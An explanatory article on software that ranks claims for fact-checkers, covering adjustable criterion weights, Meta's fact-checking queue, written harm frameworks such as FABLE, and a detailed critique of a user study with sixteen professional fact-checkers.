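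Learning from labelled claims can fix some scoring errors and cause others. The correction method raised the score of the Obama claim to 0.80, but it lowered the score of "I have no loans from Russia", which was also check-worthy, from 0.30 to −0.33. It also lowered the score of a claim about the Middle East's influence on prices from 0.70, which was correct, to −0.03. Amatya and colleagues attribute such failures to similar-looking claims whose labels push the score in the wrong direction. A fact-checker's feedback on one claim could therefore make the scores of other claims less accurate.

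#### Changing news

A harm classifier trained on pandemic tweets has had many examples of false cures for a virus but probably few of false remedies for lead in tap water. The test results for the prototype's classifiers do not measure this weakness, because the test tweets come from the same months and keyword search as the training tweets.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly checkworthiness models go out of date. *IAI Group at CheckThat! 2024* reports a sharp drop in Arabic results between a practice test and the final one, and suggests that the model may have learned the training data too closely. A good practice score may therefore not hold up on a later test, but the drop need not be due to the passage of time. Amatya and colleagues corrected scores for the 2016 debates using labels from 2012. They did not try labels from 2016 for comparison, so the effect of the four-year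 gap is unknown.

Users can also respond to this problem by lowering the weight of a criterion whose scores have become unreliable, or by adding a custom criterion for a new topic. An organisation can retrain the model on recent claims, or update the labelled examples behind the correction method, which Amatya and colleagues have yet to test.

#### Disputed labels

One tweet in the COVID-19 dataset claimed that Boris Johnson closed Britain's bars and restaurants only after Emmanuel Macron threatened to shut the border, and blamed Johnson's leadership for deaths. Its final labels were "probably contains no false info", "definitely harmful", "rumor, or conspiracy" and "very urgent" to check. Another editor could reasonably call the tweet ordinary political criticism and agree with a model that gave it a low harm score, but that score would count as an error in the test.

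Disagreement between annotators probably explains only part of the classifiers' error rate. If annotators answered "yes" about as often as "yes" appears in the final labels, a kappa of 0.70 means they matched the final label on professional checking for about 90 per cent of the tweets. The classifier matched it for 71 per cent. The comparison is rough, partly because the annotators helped set the final labels, but it suggests the classifier made many mistakes that a person would not have made.

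Fact-checkers can adjust the weights to reflect their priorities, but not to change what a criterion means. The prototype's harm score covers damage to companies and products as well as to people, so an editor looking for threats to health cannot use that slider to separate them from other harms. She needs a different criterion or a model trained on her own labels.

### Which groups benefit from a definition

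The definition of "check-worthy" also affects whose problems reach the list. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, argue that a definition based on the general public's interest leaves out falsehoods aimed at a minority, such as an immigrant community, unless they also affect other groups.

Neumann and Wolczynski (2023) simulated the problem in *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?* They used a real network of Twitter followers with a majority community, a minority community and a small group of experts. One topic mattered more to the majority and another to the minority. Simulated users posted, read and shared claims, and what they read changed their beliefs. Halfway through, a model began to rank claims by predicted checkworthiness multiplied by predicted reach, so a highly checkworthy claim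 ranked low if few people were likely to see it. Fact-checkers checked the top-ranked claims, and any found false were removed from the network.

The researchers varied which claims the model learned from, who labelled them and how fact-checkers used the ranking. They measured benefit by how much users' beliefs improved compared with no fact-checking, giving more weight to topics that mattered to each user. In the table, higher numbers mean more benefit, and the last column is the majority's benefit divided by the minority's. Only rows about the same choice are comparable.

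| Choice | Option | Whole network | Majority | Minority | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training claims | Most viral overall | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 1.33 |
| Training claims | Most viral in each community | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.022 | 1.86 |
| Labellers | Random users | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 1.70 |
| Labellers | Equal numbers from each community | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 1.82 |
| Labellers | The community that knows the topic best | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 1.50 |
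| Claims to check | Top of the whole list | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 1.94 |
| Claims to check | Top of each topic | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 1.32 |

Representing each community equally in the training data helped both groups but widened the gap between them. Taking the top claims from each topic narrowed the gap. It helped the minority but reduced the benefit to the majority and to the network as a whole.

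Neumann and Wolczynski present the numbers as a way to rank the options within their simulation, not as estimates for real platforms. The results about labellers need particular caution because the printed formula may contain a mistake. It makes people who believe a falsehood more likely to mark it for checking than people who know better, which is hard to reconcile with the large benefit from knowledgeable labellers. The effect of choosing claims by topic is easier to explain, since this method reserves half of the checks for the topic that matters more to the minority.

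Sliders for harm or public interest cannot guarantee a balance of topics. A tool would need a separate setting that reserves places for each topic, much as Full Fact's morning list does. The software would also put some claims under the wrong topic, an error that Neumann and Wolczynski left out of their simulation.

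## What fact-checkers say about tools whose ranking they cannot inspect

Meta, then called Facebook, built a black-box ranking for the organisations in its Third-Party Fact-Checking programme. It paid them to check posts on its platforms and gave them a list, "the queue", of posts that users had reported or that its software had flagged as possibly false. When an organisation rated a post false, Meta could show it to fewer people and notify those who had shared it.

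### Complaints about Meta's queue

Full Fact's *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020) draws on interviews with 19 fact-checking teams in February and March 2020, each lasting about 90 minutes. The teams included Full Fact's own and some that did not work with Meta. Meta funded the report, which could have discouraged criticism, but many of the teams' comments about the queue were unfavourable.

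Partners did not know what criteria Meta's software used to select posts. They saw viral posts in CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking popular content, that never appeared in the queue, and the queue contained posts they had not seen in CrowdTangle. Liu and colleagues, citing Full Fact's report, write that this lack of clarity made the ranking hard to trust. Staff at Teyit, a Turkish organisation, bookmarked claims in the queue, which gave Meta's software data to learn from, but they could not tell whether it learned anything.

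Many other complaints were about the contents of the queue. One interviewee counted more than 1,000 items, and others found advertisements and music videos, which showing partners the formula would not have removed. Skilled researchers regularly watched eight-minute videos to find out whether they contained anything to check. Africa Check's office in Senegal said that Meta's software would not understand a claim in Wolof, and that most of what the office saw was advertising or opinion. Another interviewee estimated that about 30 per cent of the claims were checkable, up from none a year earlier.

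Adjustable weights might have solved some of these problems. Partners thought the queue gave too much weight to virality, so that accurate news articles appeared in it just because many people had shared them. With a slider, partners could have reduced that weight. But a slider would not have helped with a type of hoax that the makers of Trendolizer, another monitoring tool, had seen in the Philippines. Each time someone shared a fake report of a celebrity's death, the page generated a new web address, and Meta's software treated every address as a separate item. Hundreds of copies could circulate while each one looked unpopular. To rank the hoax properly, the software would first have to group the copies as one claim.

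The Philippine organisation Rappler said organised groups could manipulate the reports that fed the queue. Publishing the exact formula might have made this easier, so a platform has a reason to explain its ranking to partners without making it public.

Some partners still valued the queue. One editor found its "combined score" helpful, and another fact-checker said the queue showed posts the team would otherwise have missed. Fact-checkers can therefore find a ranking useful without understanding it, and their complaints about secrecy do not prove that the ranking is poor. Most partners also used other ways of finding claims, so they could still find posts that were missing from the queue.

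Full Fact urged Meta to explain which AI models produced which parts of the queue. Later that year, Full Fact (2020) published a second report on its own experience as a partner and noted that it was not party to Meta's internal discussions. Free Press Unlimited's *Report on the Facebook Third-Party Fact-Checking programme* lists the recommendations, which include adding a graph to the queue that shows each post's shares over time. Partners could have used the graph to judge one criterion themselves even if Meta had kept the formula secret.

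In footnotes to their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues describe both the partnership and CrowdTangle as suspended. They give no dates or countries, so the footnotes do not establish that Meta ended the partnership everywhere.

### What other tools let users change

CrowdTangle gave users more control than the queue did. They chose which pages and groups to follow, searched them by keyword, and could set an alert for posts on a topic, for example coronavirus and 5G, that were gaining attention at a certain speed. PolitiFact spent up to a day a week building and maintaining its lists of pages and groups, and fact-checkers welcomed the ready-made lists that CrowdTangle's staff sometimes supplied. Other teams used the tool less because they lacked confidence with it or because it handled their language badly. Sliders take much less time to set than lists, but a small team would still have to decide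 whether adjusting them was worth the time.

Full Fact's software lets users search and filter claims from the news and distinguishes types of claim, such as statistics and predictions, but these features filter claims rather than weight them. Meedan, a technology non-profit, has built software for tip lines, the phone numbers and chat accounts where the public can send suspect messages. Some of these services also detect claims. Liu and colleagues conclude from earlier research and industry reports that most existing tools do not directly help fact-checkers to prioritise.

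### What fact-checkers asked for

The clearest requests for adjustable weights appear in *Human-centered NLP Fact-checking* (Liu, Das and colleagues, 2023). The researchers held co-design sessions, in which future users help design a tool, with 22 professionals from nine countries, including five current or former editors. In the first session, each participant talked through claims they had checked. In the second, 20 of them tried eight demonstrations of language software, then sketched their own tools with a designer and an AI researcher. Some of the demonstrations showed a prepared mix of right and wrong results.

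The sessions produced 11 ideas, including a claim filter that users could personalise. One participant wanted to weight the criteria and have the model learn from feedback. Another wanted to lower a claim's position if its score was too high. Four thought claims with publicly available evidence should rank higher, and two wanted to compare how fast claims were spreading.

These participants did not assume the scores would be right. One wanted the tool to state its error rate, and another expected to use it for some time before choosing a cut-off. The participant who wanted to correct rankings also saw a risk that if fact-checkers labelled many claims just after a big news event, the model might keep ranking similar claims highly long after the story had faded.

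In the sessions, the researchers demonstrated AI tools and then asked for ideas about AI tools, which encouraged requests of this kind. Two of the researchers, Houjiang Liu and Matthew Lease, later built the prototype with sliders. Its design follows from their earlier findings, so it is not independent evidence that fact-checkers want weights.

For *Misinformation as a Harm*, Sehat, Li and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 fact-checkers from 15 countries for about an hour each. They recruited 12 through personal contacts and 11 by emailing certified organisations. Eighteen worked in organisations with more than 12 employees, so few came from small teams. A few wanted a tool to show why it rated a claim harmful, as well as how harmful. One explained that a claim may be dangerous because many people have shared it or because its effect is very direct, and that knowing which would help them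 prioritise. Separate scores for such factors would meet this request, even without sliders. A Nigerian editor came closer to asking for adjustable weights. He wanted the system to give more weight to falsehoods about COVID-19 and politics because of conditions in his country.

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed 10 professional fact-checkers in June and July 2024, asking how they had checked a recent claim and which automated tools they used at each step. The researchers concluded that a good explanation traces the model's reasoning, refers to specific evidence, and points out uncertainty and missing information. They studied the whole fact-checking process, including verdicts, so only part of their work concerns ranking.

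Their conclusions nevertheless show that sliders leave part of the ranking unexplained. Suppose a tool shows that the boiled-water message scored 0.20 for harm and that the harm weight is 1.00. The user can work out how these numbers affect the ranking, but not why the model assigned the 0.20. An explanation that met Warren and colleagues' requirements might show that the model detected no threatening words and had no information about lead in the city's pipes, which would give her a reason to ignore the score.

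### Written criteria as another form of control

Fact-checkers can also control their choices by agreeing on written questions and answering them for each claim. Every organisation in Full Fact's 2020 interviews could clearly state its selection criteria, and nearly all of these criteria gave priority to potential harm. Yet few of the people Sehat and colleagues interviewed had a systematic method for assessing harm or choosing the most harmful claims. Both findings can hold because a team can agree on its criteria and still argue about each case.

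#### FABLE

Sehat and colleagues developed a questionnaire called FABLE, after the initials of its five dimensions. Each dimension has several questions, and the table applies some of them to the boiled-water message.

| Dimension | Some of the questions | Answers for the message |
|---|---|---|
| Social fragmentation | Does it question trust in public institutions, science, the media or other people? | No |
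| Actionability | Does it contain an explicit call to action? | Yes: it tells parents to boil the water |
| Believability | Is good information that refutes it hard to find? Does the sender have many followers? | Partly: a fact-check exists, but in another country. The sender is not well known |
| Likelihood of spread | Do the people spreading it have a broad reach? | No |
| Exploitativeness | Does it refer to children? Does it cause fear? | It mentions babies, but reassures their parents |

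A fact-checker ends up with a profile of the claim, in this case high on actionability and low on spread, but no total score. None of the key questions covers how badly lead could injure a baby. Sehat and colleagues leave organisations to decide which kinds of harm matter most. They argue that people can compare urgency within one kind of harm, since a dangerous health claim becomes more urgent as it spreads. But they also argue that no calculation can show whether harm to health outweighs damage to an election.

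They illustrate this with a false claim that COVID-19 vaccines prevent women from becoming pregnant and a political candidate's accusation that a rival committed sexual assault. Both may be likely to spread, and neither calls for action. The first may be more believable, while the second may do more to weaken trust in democratic institutions, so two organisations could reasonably choose different claims to check.

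One of the four professionals who reviewed FABLE warned against adding together the scores for its dimensions. The prototype adds scores, but FABLE's users have to settle trade-offs through discussion. This takes longer but lets them treat each case differently. Sehat and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire is slow at first and that their evaluation by four reviewers was "not robust".

#### Cunliffe-Jones's harm model

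Cunliffe-Jones's model, built from his study of 250 claims, is more sequential. It defines harm as an injury that others can verify, such as damage to health, public policy or a business. A false belief or a passing emotion is not enough. Before a fact-checker can conclude that a claim could cause a particular harm, earlier research must show that claims of this kind have caused it, and evidence about the claim, its audience and its context must show that it could happen again.

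The fact-checker then works through his three questions in order. For the boiled-water message, she would reason roughly as follows:

1. **Would believers have a substantially false understanding?** Yes. They would think the lead had gone.
2. **Do enough people believe it to cause the harm?** One family is enough to harm one baby. She would look for replies from parents who accept the advice. If she found none, she would consider whether the message is plausible, easy to follow, familiar, emotionally powerful and from a trusted source. Boiling does kill germs, and the advice comes from other parents, so some readers will probably believe it.
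3. **Do the believers have the means and the motive to act?** Yes. They have kettles, and their babies need feeding.

She would conclude that the message could cause harm now. Its low spread score would reduce its total in a weighted sum that includes spread, but Cunliffe-Jones's model only requires enough believers for the harm to occur. The football fan's complaint that a referee "murdered" his team, which received a high harm score in the earlier example, would fail the first question because readers would not think that anyone had died.

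The model has exceptions for claims that can do damage even if nobody believes them, such as false stories that distress a traumatised person or headlines that lure people into downloading a computer virus. It sorts claims into groups but does not rank them within a group, so a team with twenty potentially harmful claims would still have to choose among them. The first question also requires judging how false a claim is, and that judgement can only be provisional until someone has checked the claim.

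Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison studied the first trial and found that the process could help focus limited resources on the most urgent claims. Cunliffe-Jones writes that researchers still need to examine how consistently people apply the criteria and compare the predictions with real outcomes.

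With either method, a person can override a model's mistaken harm score, but only after reading the claim. Written criteria therefore work better for choosing from a shortlist than for sorting everything that software like Full Fact's collects. A tool with sliders can reorder a much longer list, but it repeats the model's mistakes throughout.

### Who should set the criteria

#### Individuals or organisations

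Liu, Das and colleagues argue for personalisation because both fact-checkers and organisations differ in the criteria they use to judge checkworthiness and how much they emphasise each. Individuals may also know things that a central policy misses. A French interviewee told Sehat and colleagues that judging a claim's importance takes a person with local knowledge, and doubted that a tool could do better.

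But personal control can strengthen personal bias. One participant in the co-design sessions admitted to sometimes following personal interests at the expense of local claims that readers would have found harder to check themselves. With adjustable weights, a fact-checker could build such a preference into every search. The same claim might rank high for one fact-checker and low for a colleague with different settings. Together they would cover a wider range of claims, but the organisation could struggle to explain why it checked one claim and ignored another.

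Sehat and colleagues favour using research, existing policy and expert or community consensus to decide which kinds of harm take priority, with an exception for imminent physical danger. One of their interviewees wanted everyone on a team to be able to see and discuss how a tool made its decisions, so that no one person controlled them. An organisation could follow this advice by setting default weights and letting staff change them for a particular search.

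*Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) draws on interviews with eight members of fact-checking teams at two organisations and reports significant differences in their practices. A ranking tool with fixed weights would either favour one team's way of working or fit neither very well.

#### Platforms that pay

A platform can see how widely a post has spread and who has reported it, which helps with ranking, but its interests may differ from its partners'. Full Fact reports that partners chose their claims independently and that Meta did not discuss their selections with them. Meta still influenced those choices through the queue and payment. Some partners had monthly targets, which made straightforward claims attractive. Several fact-checkers interviewed by Sehat and colleagues said that platforms had content they wanted to prioritise, and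 some felt pressure to write as many articles as possible because platforms paid them per article.

If a platform pays a flat fee per article, a fact-checking organisation short of money has a reason to choose claims that take two hours to check over those that take two days. Adjustable weights would not remove this pressure, but they might make it easier to notice when the team's choices depart from its stated priorities.

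Full Fact cites research by Lucas Graves and Alexios Mantzarlis that found 30 per cent of Meta's partners saw fighting viral rumours as their main purpose, three times the proportion among other fact-checkers. Organisations with this aim may have been more likely to join Meta's programme, so the figures do not show that Meta changed anyone's priorities. However, organisations that started out checking politicians told Full Fact that they now checked far more online content, specifically from Facebook.

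Meta has also helped fund alternatives to its own ranking. It supported early work on FABLE with a gift, and the Facebook Journalism Project was among the first funders of Cunliffe-Jones's research. He says his funders did not influence the scope or findings of the research.

### What a record of the settings would let an editor review

A tool could save the weights behind each list, along with the scores, the wording of any custom criteria and the claims that the fact-checker chose. An editor could then find out why a claim ranked low. Suppose the plain weighted sum gave the boiled-water message the same total on two days:

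| | Harm score | Harm weight | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Tuesday | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

If nothing else changed, the totals match, but for different reasons. On Monday the fact-checker gave harm the maximum weight, but the model underestimated the harm. On Tuesday the model recognised the harm, but the fact-checker gave it little weight. The editor should report the first problem to whoever maintains the model and discuss the second with her colleague. Without the record, she could not tell whether the model's estimate or the fact-checker's weight had caused the low ranking.

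She could also recalculate old lists with different weights. If the same ten claims ranked highest under every setting her team had used, the sliders had made little difference to what people saw first. If the lists varied but the team kept choosing the same kinds of claim, the team was probably basing its choices on something other than the ranking.

Participants in the co-design sessions proposed a related tool that would show fact-checkers the topics and sources of the claims they had selected and warn them of possible bias. One participant objected that if most of the false claims came from one political party, an even balance would create a false equivalence. An editor reading such a record would need to know which claims had been available as well as which ones her colleagues had picked. The record would still leave out claims that the software had discarded before ranking, unless the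 tool saved those too.

### From requests to better choices

Interviews are a good way to learn about problems outsiders would not see, such as the music videos in Meta's queue or the pressure to meet monthly targets. They are less reliable for estimating how many fact-checkers want sliders. The samples were small, the participants had agreed to spend an hour or more talking about their work and its tools, and the researchers did not measure how often anyone would adjust a weight.

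Interviews also cannot show that giving fact-checkers what they ask for would improve their choice of claims. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an automated disinformation detector explained its results in writing. The explanations helped members of the public identify false information but did not improve journalists' performance.

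## The study with sixteen fact-checkers: one adjustable score against four

Liu and colleagues went beyond interviews and watched sixteen professional fact-checkers use adjustable weights to look for claims in two versions of the prototype. One had a single slider for overall checkworthiness, and the other had a slider for each of four criteria. The study appears to be the only published test of such sliders with professional fact-checkers.

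Both versions let users change the ranking and add custom criteria, so the study compares one adjustable score with four. It cannot show how either version compares with a black-box ranking, because nobody used one during the experiment.

### The participants and their task

Fourteen of the participants were full-time journalists who check facts, and two were researchers at fact-checking organisations who had done the job before. Seven worked in the United States, three in India, two each in South Africa and Nepal, and one each in Britain and Australia. Their experience ranged from 18 months to 17 years, with a median of just over three years.

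Liu and colleagues looked mainly for organisations that mentioned partnerships with Meta, Meedan or Full Fact, because staff at such organisations were likely to know claim-monitoring software. All 16 participants had used tools for monitoring social media, and 11 had used tools made for fact-checkers. Ten said that at least 60 per cent of the claims they checked came from such tools. They could judge a new search tool well, but many also worked daily with rankings they could not inspect, which may have made them unusually receptive to sliders.

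Each session took about an hour and a half on Zoom. Beforehand, participants watched a tutorial and rated the importance of the four criteria. They then had to imagine the start of a working day and look for claims about COVID-19 to recommend to an editor. With each version of the tool, they worked through the same steps:

1. They collected as many interesting claims as they could.
2. They wrote a custom criterion and collected more claims with its help.
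3. They chose the three most checkworthy claims from everything they had collected.

The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups, which used the versions in opposite orders. The software logged searches, slider movements and selections. Participants filled in a questionnaire after each version, and at the end they explained their choices in an interview.

The task favoured using the sliders. In pilot tests, people with a narrow assignment, such as finding claims about how COVID-19 affected marginalised groups, worked quickly with a keyword search and a few sliders, especially the one for harm, and tended not to weigh the criteria against each other. People with an open-ended assignment used more of the tool's features, so Liu and colleagues chose one for the main study. A fact-checker who already knows what she is looking for may have much less use for four sliders than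 the participants did.

### What the two versions shared

| | One-score version | Four-criteria version |
|---|---|---|
| Checkworthiness sliders | One, labelled "checkworthy" | Verifiable, likely false, likely harmful, of interest to the public |
| Search box, with a slider for similarity to the query | Yes | Yes |
| Custom criteria, each with its own slider | Yes | Yes |
| Tweets to choose from | One set | A different set |

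The overall score in the one-score version came from a classifier about as accurate as the other four.

Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, so moving a single slider between settings above zero doesn't change the order until the user enters a query or creates a custom criterion. After a search, the slider shifts the balance between checkworthiness and similarity to the query. The four sliders can reorder the list without a search, so the four-criteria version gave users more influence over the ranking as well as more sliders.

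The four-score version also gave participants more information, since they could see four named criteria and the ranking drew on four separate scores. If they chose better claims with this version, this might be because they could adjust the criteria, because the names reminded them what to look for, or because the additional scores improved the list. Another version with the same four criteria at fixed weights would have helped separate these explanations.

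The different sets of tweets are another problem. Liu and colleagues used them so that participants would not recognise claims from the first round, and they acknowledge that the topics may have affected the comparison. One set may have contained more claims worth checking. Swapping the sets for half of the participants would have dealt with this, but they do not say they did this.

### How participants used the sliders

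Before adding custom criteria, participants moved the checkworthiness sliders an average of 6.44 times in the four-criteria version and 1.38 times in the one-score version. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the version made no difference, but most of it comes from having four sliders to move instead of one. On average, participants moved each slider 1.6 times in the four-criteria version and the single slider 1.4 times in the other. Over the whole session, including after they added custom criteria, they moved each of the four sliders about 2.5 times and the single one about 2.7 times.

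The fact-checkers' habits varied widely. Participants P2 and P16 changed their settings repeatedly, while P13 relied on searches and custom criteria instead of sorting claims by any of the four criteria.

#### Stated importance and actual weights

The table compares how participants rated the four criteria, on a scale of 1 to 5, with the weights they set for them, from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | Stated importance | Ease of identifying such claims | Mean weight when selecting a claim | Mean weight over the session | Slider movements: mean (median) |
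|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | 4.44 | 4.13 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 2.69 (2.5) |
| Likely false | 4.63 | 3.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 2.25 (2.0) |
| Likely harmful | 4.81 | 4.31 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 3.06 (1.0) |
| Of interest to the public | 4.50 | 4.25 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 2.13 (1.5) |

Harm received the highest importance rating but only the third-highest weight, while verifiability received the lowest rating and the highest weight. The ratings are a weak guide to priorities, though, because the median was 5 out of 5 for every criterion. When the researchers asked for a ranking instead, eight participants placed verifiability first or joint first, eight placed harm there, two public interest and one falsehood.

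It is odd, then, that "likely false" had the second-highest weight. The ratings for ease suggest an explanation. An experienced fact-checker can often tell at a glance that a claim is harmful, but she can't be sure it is false until she has checked it. She may turn up the "likely false" slider because she wants the model's help, even if she cares more about harm. If so, a high weight can mean that a criterion matters to the user or that she finds it hard to judge alone. An editor reviewing a record of her staff's settings would need to ask which.

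Liu and colleagues conclude that verifiability and harm mattered most, since verifiability had the highest average weight and participants moved the harm slider most often on average. But the median participant moved the harm slider only once, fewer times than any other slider, so a few people who moved it many times must have raised the average. Participants also gave harm less weight than falsehood.

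#### A doubtful test

The researchers also report that the weights over the whole session differed significantly between the criteria. They used a Friedman test, which ranks the criteria within each participant's results and checks whether the ranks differ by more than chance would explain. They report a statistic of 6.156 and a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the criteria really had equal weights. With four criteria, however, that statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05.

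The researchers' table lists the p-value as 0.04, roughly what the test would produce for three criteria. The p-values for their two other tests on the slider data also fit three criteria instead of four, and two of the statistics in the table are swapped. These discrepancies suggest a mistake in the analysis, but it is unclear what the mistake was.

Pairwise comparisons suggest that participants gave public interest less weight than each of the other three criteria, with printed p-values of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02. A strict correction for all six comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.008, which the results at 0.01 and 0.02 would not meet. Participants may well have cared less about public interest, but the evidence is weaker than the paper implies.

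### The order in which participants applied the criteria

Liu and colleagues conclude from the interviews and slider settings that most participants applied the criteria in a particular order, with up to three levels. A claim first has to meet any prerequisites. The fact-checker then considers criteria whose importance depends on the context, and turns to less important ones if time allows or if the others are not enough to decide.

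The researchers charted each participant's settings over time and assigned each criterion a level. A weight that stayed high suggested a prerequisite, one that changed often suggested a contextual criterion, and one that stayed low suggested a less important criterion. They found the full three-level order in eight participants, a partial order with two levels in six, and no order in two: P13, who had not adjusted the four criteria, and P9, whose settings did not match P9's own account of them.

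Six participants said they would start with verifiability. P2, a South African fact-checker, called it "non-negotiable". She then weighed harm and public interest together, because an article about a harmful claim that few people care about might only publicise it. P3, P6 and P14 said they would look next for claims likely to be false, because the social media platforms that worked with their organisations prioritised falsehoods. The order in which a fact-checker applies criteria can therefore reflect a business partner's wishes as well as journalistic judgement.

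#### P7 and P10

P7, also from South Africa, typed a query, set verifiability and falsehood to 0.50 each, and selected a claim. He then changed the query, raised verifiability to 0.75, lowered falsehood to 0.26, and made another selection. He did not adjust harm or public interest during this stage. Afterwards he said he saw no reason to turn verifiability down, but the other criteria were "more situational" and he adjusted them when the results disappointed him.

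The ranking formula weighted P7's preference for verifiability more heavily than his sliders suggested. Because the prototype squares the weights, verifiability at 0.75 counted about eight times as much as falsehood at 0.26, and 56 times as much as each of the two criteria he had left at 0.10. In a plain weighted sum, it would have counted about three times as much as falsehood. P7 may have wanted verifiability to take almost strict priority, but nobody asked him whether the list matched his intentions.

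P10, from India, mostly used the sliders as on/off switches, with nearly all settings close to 0 or 1. P10 set public interest to 0.99 and quickly selected a claim, then raised harm and falsehood to 1.00. After turning public interest and harm off and on again, they made two more selections. For the next one, they turned falsehood off and raised verifiability to 1.00, explaining that harm and public interest should take precedence over verifiability. Tick boxes would have worked almost as well for P10. P16, by contrast, used many intermediate settings, such as 0.39, 0.47 and 0.68.

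Liu and colleagues classed verifiability as less important for P10 because P10 used it only once. But when P10 made that last selection, verifiability had the same weight as harm and public interest. The chart supports P10's own account if importance is measured by how long each slider stayed up, but not if it is measured by how much each criterion counted when P10 picked the claim.

#### Harm before verifiability

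All three participants from India put harm before verifiability, contrary to the common assumption that fact-checkers consider only claims they can verify. P8 said his organisation responds to some very harmful claims even when a direct fact-check is impossible. It publishes other relevant opinions alongside them, hoping to stop one inflammatory opinion from setting off more misinformation. P10 argued that a harmful claim deserves more attention than a verifiable one, and that fact-checkers can easily move on to verifiable claims, which may take less time.

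Three people cannot represent a country's fact-checkers, and Liu and colleagues call for more research on regional differences. Still, developers face a practical problem, because a tool that removed every unverifiable claim would suit P2 but hide some of the claims that P8 most wanted to see.

Priorities also change over time. P3, from Britain, said his answer would depend on the day. For the previous two months his team had concentrated on claims about Israel and Gaza, and topic and public interest had mattered most. At the height of the pandemic, potential harm had mattered most. Even if a fixed order of criteria had been right for him at first, it would have gone out of date.

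#### How strong the evidence for an order is

Combining interviews with logs is an advantage because people often follow habits that they do not describe when asked, and the logs could reveal them. Sehat and colleagues, who relied on interviews alone, found few fact-checkers with a systematic method for judging harm.

But the researchers assigned the levels by hand, and in four of the six partial cases they marked some levels with a question mark. Their rules are also easy to satisfy, because almost any series of slider movements leaves one weight high, another changed and another untouched, even if the user is only trying things out. The researchers do not report checking the levels by predicting them from each person's interview before looking at the settings, or by asking someone who had not heard the interviews to label the charts.

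The procedure may also have encouraged participants to form a plan. Before they used the tool, they had to rank the four criteria in a questionnaire, and an interviewer then asked how they would use them to sort claims. The three-level order is a reasonable basis for designing the next tool, but it is still unclear whether fact-checkers follow it in their everyday work.

### Whether participants found better claims

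The table gives averages per participant for the stage before custom criteria.

| Measure | One-score version | Four-criteria version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 2.00 | 2.56 | 0.25 |
| Movements of the checkworthiness sliders | 1.38 | 6.44 | Below 0.01 |
| Movements of the query-similarity slider | 1.12 | 1.44 | 0.19 |
| Interesting claims collected | 5.25 | 5.44 | 0.57 |
| Final picks that came from this stage | 1.44 | 2.06 | 0.04 |
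| Final picks divided by claims collected | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The rise in final picks from 1.44 to 2.06 is the most important result for the sliders. Its p-value of 0.04 is below the usual limit of 0.05, but the researchers ran six tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the version had no effect on anything and the tests were independent, there would still be a 26 per cent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. A strict correction would lower the limit to about 0.008, and only the difference in slider movements would pass.

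Liu and colleagues describe this result inconsistently. They call the influence on claim selection "small but insignificant" in one passage, but write in their discussion that ranking by several criteria helped participants identify more checkworthy claims. With only 16 participants, the study could also have been too small to detect a real benefit from the four sliders.

#### What the number of final picks measures

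Every participant had to choose three claims with each version, however good or bad the list was. The researchers counted how many of those three the participant had found before writing a custom criterion. If a fact-checker found one of her picks by that point with the one-score version and two with the four-criteria version, the difference would show that she found more of her picks early, which may save her time, but not that the claims she chose with the four-criteria version were better.

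Participants were supposed to choose only three claims with each version, but the counts are higher. Adding the picks from before and after the custom criteria gives an average of 3.32 per participant with the one-score version and 3.81 with the four-criteria version. That makes 114 picks across all 16 participants, when there should have been 96. Some participants may have chosen more than three claims, or the software may have counted a claim twice when someone selected it at both stages. The excess is larger for the four-criteria version, so it could account for part of that version's apparent lead.

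#### Different claims across the group

The researchers also counted how many different claims the participants chose as a group. If five people picked the same tweet, it counted once.

| Different claims | One-score version | Four-criteria version |
|---|---|---|
| Collected before custom criteria | 63 | 43 |
| Collected over the whole session | 87 | 72 |
| Final picks found before custom criteria | 19 | 23 |
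| Final picks over the whole session | 36 | 31 |

Liu and colleagues write that the four-criteria version ultimately yielded the most claims to check, citing its 23 final picks against 19 for the one-score version. Over the whole session, the one-score version had more picks, 36 against 31.

Neither comparison settles which version is better, because a larger number of different claims can be good or bad. It means the 16 fact-checkers covered a wider range of claims, but also that they agreed less about what deserves checking. If a few tweets were clearly more important than the rest, a good ranking would lead everyone to those few, and the count would fall. The averages imply that the fact-checkers made 53 final picks across 36 different claims with the one-score version, and 61 picks across 31 claims with the four-criteria version. Picks overlapped more in the four-criteria version, perhaps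 because the sliders brought the same strong claims to the top for many people, or because that set of tweets had fewer good candidates.

Participants at first collected more different claims with the one-score version. The researchers suggest that having fewer sliders to explore left participants more time to refine their queries and read the results. The logs don't fit this explanation well, because participants made slightly fewer searches with that version (2.00 against 2.56). The researchers set no strict time limit and do not report how long each stage took, so it is unclear from the logs whether either version saved time.

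#### No outside judgement of the picks

Participants judged their own picks, and nobody else rated them. A claim counted as "checkworthy" in the results if the person who found it placed it among her best three, even if she had missed a much more important claim because of the ranking.

Editors could have rated all the picks without knowing which version each came from. The researchers could also have measured effective control directly by using Alam and colleagues' imperfect labels to check whether participants who turned up the harm slider chose more harmful tweets. They report no such comparison.

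The size of the collection is another reason for caution. Participants had only about 500 tweets and no deadline, so they could scroll past a poor ranking and still find good claims. The quality of the ranking, and any influence users have over it, would matter much more with a newsroom's far longer list.

### What participants said in the questionnaires

After using each version, participants rated it from 1 to 5 on ten statements. One was about overall satisfaction, and the rest were about whether the tool helped them do something.

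| Statement | One-score version | Four-criteria version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the claims found | 3.75 | 4.19 | 0.37 |
| Understand the range of topics | 3.69 | 4.44 | 0.04 |
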